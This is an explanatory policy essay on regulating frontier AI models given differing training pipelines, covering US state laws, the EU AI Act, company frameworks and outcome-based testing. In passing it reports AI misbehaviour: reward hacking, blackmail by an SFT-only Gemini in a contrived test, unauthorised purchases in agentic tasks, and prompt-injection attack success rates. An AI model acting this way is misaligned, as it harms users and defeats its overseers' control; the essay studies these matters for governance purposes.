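# Regulating frontier AI when each developer's training pipeline is different

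## How training pipelines differ and what kinds of rule are available

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, audits and company commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its chief concern is very large-scale harm, which could come from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or from one that works around the limits its developer set. Only a few companies build such models. The models can do broadly the same things, but each company has its own training pipeline, meaning the steps that turn data and computing power into a finished model, and keeps much of it secret.

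Differences between training pipelines make rules hard to write. Requiring a particular training step may burden one company heavily, not apply to another at all, and lock in a method that engineers would otherwise drop next year. If regulators ignore training, they have to rely on tests of the finished product. Proposals take roughly four approaches: test the result, regulate the training steps, make each developer write and defend its own plan, or regulate the company and the harm rather than the model. How much the choice matters depends on how much the pipelines differ.

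### From raw data to a product

A pipeline starts with data selection. Engineers collect text, images and recordings, remove duplicates and filter what remains. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through this material, predicting each next token. The pretraining loss measures how well it predicts, and is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one in four gives a loss of about 1.39 and one in two gives 0.69, so lower is better. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure the computation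 in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant.

Developers then train the pretrained model further on chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt x with a response y that the developer would like to see, and training minimises −Σ log p(y | x) over all the examples. The calculation is nearly the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that people can do this to an existing model without knowing how its original builders made it. A pipeline can therefore run through two or three companies, none of which sees the whole.

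In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not require example answers. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs code, or it may be another model. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because training depends only on the score, a model can learn to raise it by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

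Safety training has no fixed place in this order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, credits the model's better behaviour to changes that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in RL. OpenAI also trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that plants malicious instructions for the model to resist. A law that set requirements for "the safety-training stage" would be hard to apply to a pipeline like this, where safety training is spread across several stages.

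In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which costs far less than training the student to learn the same skills from scratch. Distillation is a matter of degree, because a model can train on another model's outputs without copying it wholesale. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, but the same document lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of its synthetic training data, along with unnamed specialised models, some of them from third parties. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists Gemini models as a source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions synthetic data from "other models" without naming them.

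At the last stage, deployment, a developer adds safeguards: filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and standing instructions. These can change a product a great deal without changing the model's weights. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have identical weights but differ in how much their safeguards block in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately awkward office tasks and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Adding a written policy on when to ask the user first to GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions reduced the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% without any retraining. The policy made little difference for the newer Astra (3.4% against 3.0%). A regulator therefore has to decide early whether "the model" means the weights or the product.

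### Where the developers part ways

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models on a written statement of how to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. Their published methods use the text differently. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. They then ran RL in which an AI grader chose between pairs of answers by the same principles. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted the model to know its safety specification and reason over it before answering. They fine-tuned it on worked examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant passages, with the specification removed from the prompt, then ran RL with a grader that could read the specification.

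Both papers are old by the standards of the field. The September 2026 cards confirm that the documents still matter but add little about method. Anthropic's section on training covers everything after pretraining in one sentence, which states the aim (behaviour in line with the constitution) but no technique. OpenAI writes that it teaches the Model Spec through "a large and varied set of examples" of the principles being applied. An outsider can't tell from either passage how much of the older method is still in use.

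Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports an experiment on which training stage produces a model's safety properties. Researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the production models, which had also had RL. They measured unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in staged dilemmas, and cheating on a task where the model must speed up a program without touching the script that times it. They also ran both sets of models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The results were very similar, so for Gemini most of the properties that bear on safety seem to come from pretraining and SFT, with RL adding little.

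The researchers do not extend this finding to other companies' models, or even to later Geminis, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page already lists a Gemini 4. A commenter on the post objected that Google's safety RL might simply be weak, in which case the experiment is evidence about one team more than about RL. That objection seems fair. Even so, SFT was the stage that mattered at Google, and regulators and other outsiders cannot assume the same of other developers. Changing a model's behavior through SFT is also difficult. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from the same team, reports that removing undesirable examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The team also found traits in SFT-only Gemini that other models lack, including confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, blackmail.

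DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, became known for heavy RL on checkable tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company applied RL to a pretrained model with no SFT beforehand, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, code that passed its tests, and adherence to a set format. The model developed long step-by-step reasoning, although no one had written examples of it. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the main release DeepSeek put a small SFT stage first and added more SFT and RL afterwards. It then distilled the result into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples and no RL. Other developers also use heavy RL. OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through it, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes RL that draws on problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

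The companies use the same ingredients in training but differ in how much of each they use and which one they rely on for safety, and they mostly don't publish these details. The training sections of the OpenAI and Anthropic cards contain no compute total, no split between pretraining and RL, and no list of the tasks or graders in RL. Some disclosures are becoming less detailed. OpenAI named its broad sources of data in the *GPT-5.6* card (the public internet, partners, users, human trainers), whereas the data section of the Astra card mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. The index also added new indicators and companies that year, which may explain part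 of the drop.

European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. For transparency, it gives GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro a C+, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and DeepSeek-V4 a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, gets an A+. The group could not find summaries for 46 other models. DeepSeek's mark is low even though the company has described its RL in far more detail than the 2026 American cards do, so openness about one stage of training apparently predicts little about openness on another. The summaries also cover only content, so a regulator could not learn from even a perfect one how the developer ran its RL.

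### Four kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation studied this problem long before frontier AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which government intervenes. Government can require a certain kind of planning, prescribe the technology a company uses when it acts, or set a standard for the output.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (US National Academies, 2018) examines industries where disasters are rare but enormous. Its committee was asked to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" rules, but found that people used both labels inconsistently. The committee instead classified rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they address one component of the danger (the micro level) or the danger as a whole (the macro level). This gives four types of rule, which correspond well to the four camps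 on frontier AI.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Take a particular step. *Every model must go through RLHF.* | Reach a particular result. *Attackers may succeed in at most 10% of scenarios in a fixed test.* |
| **Macro** | Manage the whole risk. *Each developer must analyse its catastrophic risks, write a plan and follow it.* | Avoid the whole harm. *A developer must pay for any catastrophe its model causes.* |

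Micro-means rules are usually called process-based rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses compulsory RLHF as its example of a specific rule. Under such a rule, a developer that got equally good behaviour by another method would still be breaking the law.

A micro-ends rule, also known as an outcome-based or performance-based rule, avoids this problem. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran 1,810 attacks that used hidden instructions to try to redirect a model. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the 10% cap in the table, Astra would pass and Sol would fail, and the regulator would not need to know how OpenAI trained either model. Such a rule is only as good as its test, and it also needs a pass mark. Schuett and colleagues mention a rule that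 developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. This sounds like an outcome-based rule but prescribes a means, because a developer complies by running the test, whatever the score.

A macro-means rule, also called a management-based rule, requires the developer to identify its own risks and choose remedies, subject to outside checks. The developer typically produces a frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and sometimes a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Macro-ends rules leave the developer the most discretion. They impose either a general duty to avoid harm or liability after harm occurs.

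People often confuse the type of a rule with how precisely it is worded, but any of the four types can be worded broadly or specifically. Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mainly with principles under close supervision and making them more specific as regulators learn. They state the assumptions behind this advice, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Someone who doubts those assumptions should want more specific rules sooner.

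Every type of rule also needs a scope threshold, the measurement that decides which models or companies it applies to. Wang, Barocas and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator who targets the model itself has little to base a threshold on except technical properties such as compute and size, which are often poor proxies for harm. They say this produces rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they would target uses and impacts instead.

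### Two invented developers

Developers keep too much about their training pipelines secret for us to trace how a rule would apply from start to finish, so we use two invented developers instead, neither of which is meant to depict an actual company.

Developer A uses 2×10^26 FLOP to train its model, nearly all of it in pretraining. It then trains the model on a set of written principles.

**Developer B** uses 6×10^25 FLOP, less than a third as much. It starts from a model distilled from a larger teacher and uses half of its compute, 3×10^25 FLOP, for RL. B's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

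Suppose the two finished models do about equally well on capability tests. A simple rule might require every developer to run a standard set of safety tests after each 10^24 FLOP of training.

### What "technique-neutral" can mean

A rule can be neutral in the sense that its wording names no training method. Anyone can confirm this by reading the rule, and lawyers often have this sense in mind. A rule can also mention a method without being limited to it. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Wang, Barocas and colleagues quote, mentions self-supervision, the kind of learning used in pretraining. But the drafters introduced it with "including where", so a model built another way can still count.

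A rule with neutral wording can still burden developers unequally. Under the testing rule, A has to run the tests 200 times and B 60 times, though their products have similar ability. Nobody wrote the rule to target A, but it falls harder on A because it counts operations, and A's method uses more of them. In a technique-neutral rule, neither the wording nor the practical burden should depend on the training method. Checking this requires some knowledge of the pipelines, which developers keep to themselves.

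Another standard is whether the rule makes both developers' models equally safe. Nearly all of A's 200 rounds of testing fall in pretraining, on a base model that doesn't yet behave like an assistant, so they may reveal little about the product. Half of B's 60 fall during RL, when the behaviour that users will see is taking shape, so B may well learn more from fewer tests. Equalising the burden would not solve this. Suppose instead that both must filter bad examples out of their fine-tuning data, and that the burden is identical. If A's model gets its safety-relevant behaviour from fine-tuning, as Gemini seems to, the filter at least targets the right stage, though Google DeepMind's experience suggests that it may still disappoint. If B's model gets that behaviour from RL, the filter does even less. To make both models equally safe, a regulator might have to ask more of one developer than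 of the other, and so give up equal burden.

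## What current laws and company frameworks require

Legislators have mostly avoided telling developers how to train their models. The American state laws on frontier AI require each large developer to write a plan for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. The European Union does much the same but also requires developers to report how they trained the model. In both places the developer makes most of the hard decisions, including how much risk is acceptable.

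### Three state laws with a common core

California acted first with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

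The laws' key definitions are nearly identical. A frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Some summaries of New York's law are unreliable on these points. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives that law a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries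 and a minimum compute cost of $100 million, neither of which is in the amended text.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. Among other things, it must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The laws let the developer set the thresholds and choose the safeguards, and they forbid releasing a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework does.

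The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model. Every report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of these items concerns training. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets if it describes the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

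State officials receive some information that the public doesn't, including a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states.

State attorneys general enforce the laws and can sue a large developer for missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, or not following its own framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer its law, funded by the developers.

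Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must have an independent third party audit it every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the law and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

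In practice, then, the auditor would check whether Developer A followed A's plan and whether Developer B followed B's. Both could pass with plans of very different strength. The state may not learn much more than the public does, because, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. (The drafters apparently expected some copies to arrive anyway, since the law exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.)

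### Proposals to judge the plan itself

The Great American AI Act, a federal bill that a bipartisan pair of legislators published as a discussion draft in June 2026, would apply most of the state duties nationwide. It would also create licensed "independent verification organizations", private bodies that every large developer would have to hire. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, these bodies would audit compliance and assess whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so a developer could fail the assessment even if it followed its own framework.

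The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or their methods became obsolete. The verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards by rule and update the main definitions, according to the sponsor's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*.

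In exchange, the bill would for three years override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave in place state laws on the use and deployment of AI, and would still allow product liability claims. One of the laws it would override is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data. The sponsor's office presents this as relief for start-ups and open-source developers, which is reasonable, but it would also remove a source of public information about training.

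The line between development and deployment affects companies differently depending on how they train their models. It is clear when a company trains a model, releases it and moves on to the next one. But a company that keeps running RL on a released model is developing and deploying at once, and its lawyers could argue that a state rule on those updates is a rule on development.

New York might reach a similar result on its own. Its new office can already consider additional reporting requirements. A bill in committee since May 2026, LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

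### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, and called it morally binding. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure the models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls operate as intended. An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

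The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

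Under the Accord, external auditors assess whether a developer's controls work. This is harder than checking whether the developer did what it promised, which is the test in Illinois. But a company that ignores the Accord faces no legal penalty under it, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content that the AI Accountability Lab grades. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

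The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure.

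The Act gives little detail on how to do these things. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can either sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or find another way to demonstrate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

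Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework and then assesses each model's risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines its own risk tiers, which must refer to the model's capabilities, and decides which level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back the release. It sends its full justification to the AI Office in a Model Report and, in many cases, must bring in independent evaluators. This resembles the state laws, with the addition of a regulator that reviews the developer's reasoning.

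The table sorts the main duties by type. It leaves out duties to report and document, which accompany every type of rule.

| | Outcome-based | Process-based | Management-based | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53, New York RAISE Act** | None | None | Write, publish and follow a framework; set thresholds and safeguards | State offices receive reports; attorney general can sue |
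| **Illinois SB 315** | None | None | The same duties, from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly independent auditor |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Adequate security for the model | Test with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | Analyse systemic risks, decide what is acceptable and stay within it | AI Office; independent evaluators in many cases |
| **Great American AI Act (draft)** | Framework must achieve "acceptable" mitigation | None in the official summary | Write, publish and follow a framework | Licensed verifiers, CAISI, federal and state attorneys general |
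| **White House Accord (voluntary)** | Models must not break into systems in unintended ways | Monitor models during training | Internal controls, a checking team and board oversight | An auditor whom the company hires |

The outcome column lists few requirements, and none includes a number. The AI Office or a licensed verifier will decide what "adequate" and "acceptable" mean.

### Where neutral wording depends on method

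None of these texts requires RLHF, a constitution or any other training technique. Several provisions still affect developers differently depending on how they train.

Pipeline differences most plainly affect which developers the laws cover. Suppose Developers A and B both earn more than $500 million a year and have about equally capable models. A used 2×10^26 FLOP, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states. B used 6×10^25 FLOP, so it is not. Europe's presumption of systemic risk covers both. The state laws count compute used for fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid coverage by moving compute between those stages. But they do not mention distillation, and on a natural reading the compute used to train B's teacher model doesn't count towards B's total. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year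 whether to update the state's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

The definition of a modified model raises a similar problem, because the state laws have each developer explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. If developer A releases a freshly pretrained model once a year, each release is obviously new. But if developer B improves one model through RL every few weeks, B decides which updates count as substantial modifications. It is also unclear whether changes outside the weights count, because the laws define a frontier model by its training. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, and loosening a safeguard may not count as modifying the model.

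The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If an open-weight model was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, a company that uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP on RL to make it better at mathematics becomes a provider. A company that uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests does not, because that is about 0.003% of the original compute. The threshold seems a poor test for safety, since very little compute can change how safe a model is, though it does spare thousands of small companies from paperwork.

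The Code of Practice also lets developers skip some of the work, including the independent evaluation, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not bring materially different risk scenarios, must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick capability tests, and must have no known differences, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would be expected to raise the risk. The developer also needs enough insight into the reference model. Under the Code, developers are assumed to have this insight into their own models, but a company that distilled its model from a competitor's closed one would struggle to show it. The shortcut therefore favours a developer that refines one family of models in small steps over one that changes its approach or builds on somebody else's work. There is a decent safety reason for this,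 since evidence about an old model is less useful for evaluating a very different new one, but it still means more work for developers that switch methods.

European law addresses training most directly through its documentation requirements. The Act requires providers to record their training methods and techniques, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The Code's Model Documentation Form divides this into fields, including one for the main stages of training. The AI Office can request the answers, but the public doesn't see them. The form doesn't name a preferred method, but a developer with a long pipeline and several outside teacher models has more to write, and may not know how those models were trained. This seems a mild but useful departure from neutrality, because it gives the regulator some of the knowledge it needs to check its other rules.

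The state laws could influence training methods indirectly. They require a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If standards bodies come to treat one company's training recipe as best practice, other companies will have to explain why they use a different one, though they would still be free to use it.

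The drafting of the EU AI Act shows how hard it is to keep a law technology-neutral. In 2021 the Commission said its definition of an AI system aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", yet it attached a list of techniques to the definition: machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. The final Act dropped the list, which made the general definition more neutral. But legislators also added a chapter on general-purpose models, with a compute threshold and a required description of training, which made the Act less neutral for the most powerful models.

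Defenders of that choice can point out that companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, and that the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes. The threshold does make clear which companies must comply, but Wang, Barocas and colleagues would object that it is a much weaker guide to which companies are dangerous.

### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before any law required them. Their main thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with "High" and "Critical" levels for each. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and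 takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also started from dangerous capabilities, but a February 2026 rewrite changed what the company promises to do about them.

The three companies' biology thresholds measure different things, though they look similar. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework referred to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using such weapons. Google DeepMind considers whether help for attackers with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model might help a novice considerably with one step, and so cross OpenAI's threshold, without adding much to expected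 casualties.

The thresholds for AI research are even harder to compare because each company uses a different baseline. OpenAI's High level is a gain, relative to 2024, equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one of its levels at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. One of Google DeepMind's levels is AI progress at around twice its 2020–2024 pace. Training methods probably matter too, although no threshold mentions them. An extra engineer may speed up a company that mostly builds RL tasks and graders, which is largely software work, more than one that spends months waiting for a pretraining run to finish.

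Training method also affects when a company assesses its models for danger. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. Calculating it requires deciding how much a FLOP of RL counts relative to a FLOP of pretraining, and two developers could reasonably decide differently. The EU Code similarly lets developers choose whether to schedule their lighter evaluations by compute, time or stage of development.

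The companies also differ in what they promise to do when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level, and during development at its Critical level. Google DeepMind has a safety case reviewed before general release when a model reaches one of its misuse levels. Anthropic's framework, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can fairly easily compare the subjects these documents cover, but they can't rank the companies by strictness because some promises depend on what competitors do.

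The state laws still penalize companies for breaking these promises. A company that misses a demanding promise therefore breaks the law, even if it does more than a company that kept a weaker one. Until a law sets a minimum, as the federal draft and the pending New York bill would, companies face the least legal risk if they make modest promises.

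## The case for setting results and testing the finished model

A law could set a minimum for every developer by requiring the finished model to reach a set result and letting each developer choose how to train it. Regulators then wouldn't need to decide whether one company's plan was as strong as another's.

### Why regulate the result

The public cares whether a model helps someone attack a hospital, not whether it was trained with RLHF. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a version of this argument. A limit on risk directly addresses the likelihood and severity of harm. Compute and capability are only proxies for risk, so limits on them can catch harmless models.

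Developers also know their own pipelines, so they are more likely than officials to find the cheapest way to make their models safe. If a law required every company to filter its fine-tuning data, Google would have to pay for a step that often works poorly on Gemini. If the law set only the result, Google could look for a better method and would profit from finding one.

Testing the finished model also lets developers keep their training secret. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A tester then samples the system's responses and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, without seeing how the system works inside.

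Finally, a rule about results should still work when developers change their training methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft relied on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, a belief that events had already undermined. A limit on harmful results would not have needed amending when developers moved their effort into RL.

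The fullest proposal of this kind is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has an obvious interest in the outcome. Under their proposal, governments would set the results and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on cost and could lose their licences if they failed to deliver the government's results. Two American think tanks make a simpler recommendation. ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) includes "Regulate performance, not process", and R Street's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* endorses the same slogan, but the slogan doesn't specify what a regulator should measure.

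### Three results a law could set

A law could set a risk threshold, which is a cap on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

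To apply a risk threshold to an AI model, someone has to estimate how much harm the model adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this separately for each route to harm. They multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h), then subtract the same product for a world without the model:

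added harm = (N × P × h with the model) − (N × P × h without it)

In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers well. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They openly rely on their own assumptions for most of the other numbers. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any number.

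The choice of baseline also matters. If "the world without the model" includes competitors' models, each developer can cite the others' recklessness to argue that its own model adds little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers already use inconsistent baselines. Even with good estimates, a regulator would still have to choose the limit, and there is little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not relying on them alone until the estimates improve.

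A capability threshold is easier to test. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model did this before April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues set the model's budget at 100 million tokens. The rule has to fix a budget because success rates keep rising with larger ones.

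Anterola and colleagues don't want such a rule to be triggered by a single lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, one success is enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A regulator worried about luck would need a higher threshold, such as 2%, which two successes in ten would just exceed.

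A capability score also doesn't account for who can use the model. The same model is more dangerous as a free download than behind strict identity checks. Anterola and colleagues say that an auditor would need to examine those checks, the developer's monitoring and the security of the weights before giving the developer credit for them. The developer could still keep its training secret.

The third possible target is how often a model misbehaves. China already has such a standard, which Hadfield and Clark describe. Developers must have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. Compliance is simple to check, but the score may depend heavily on wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models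 switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A model that barely passes could therefore fail on a reworded version of the same questions.

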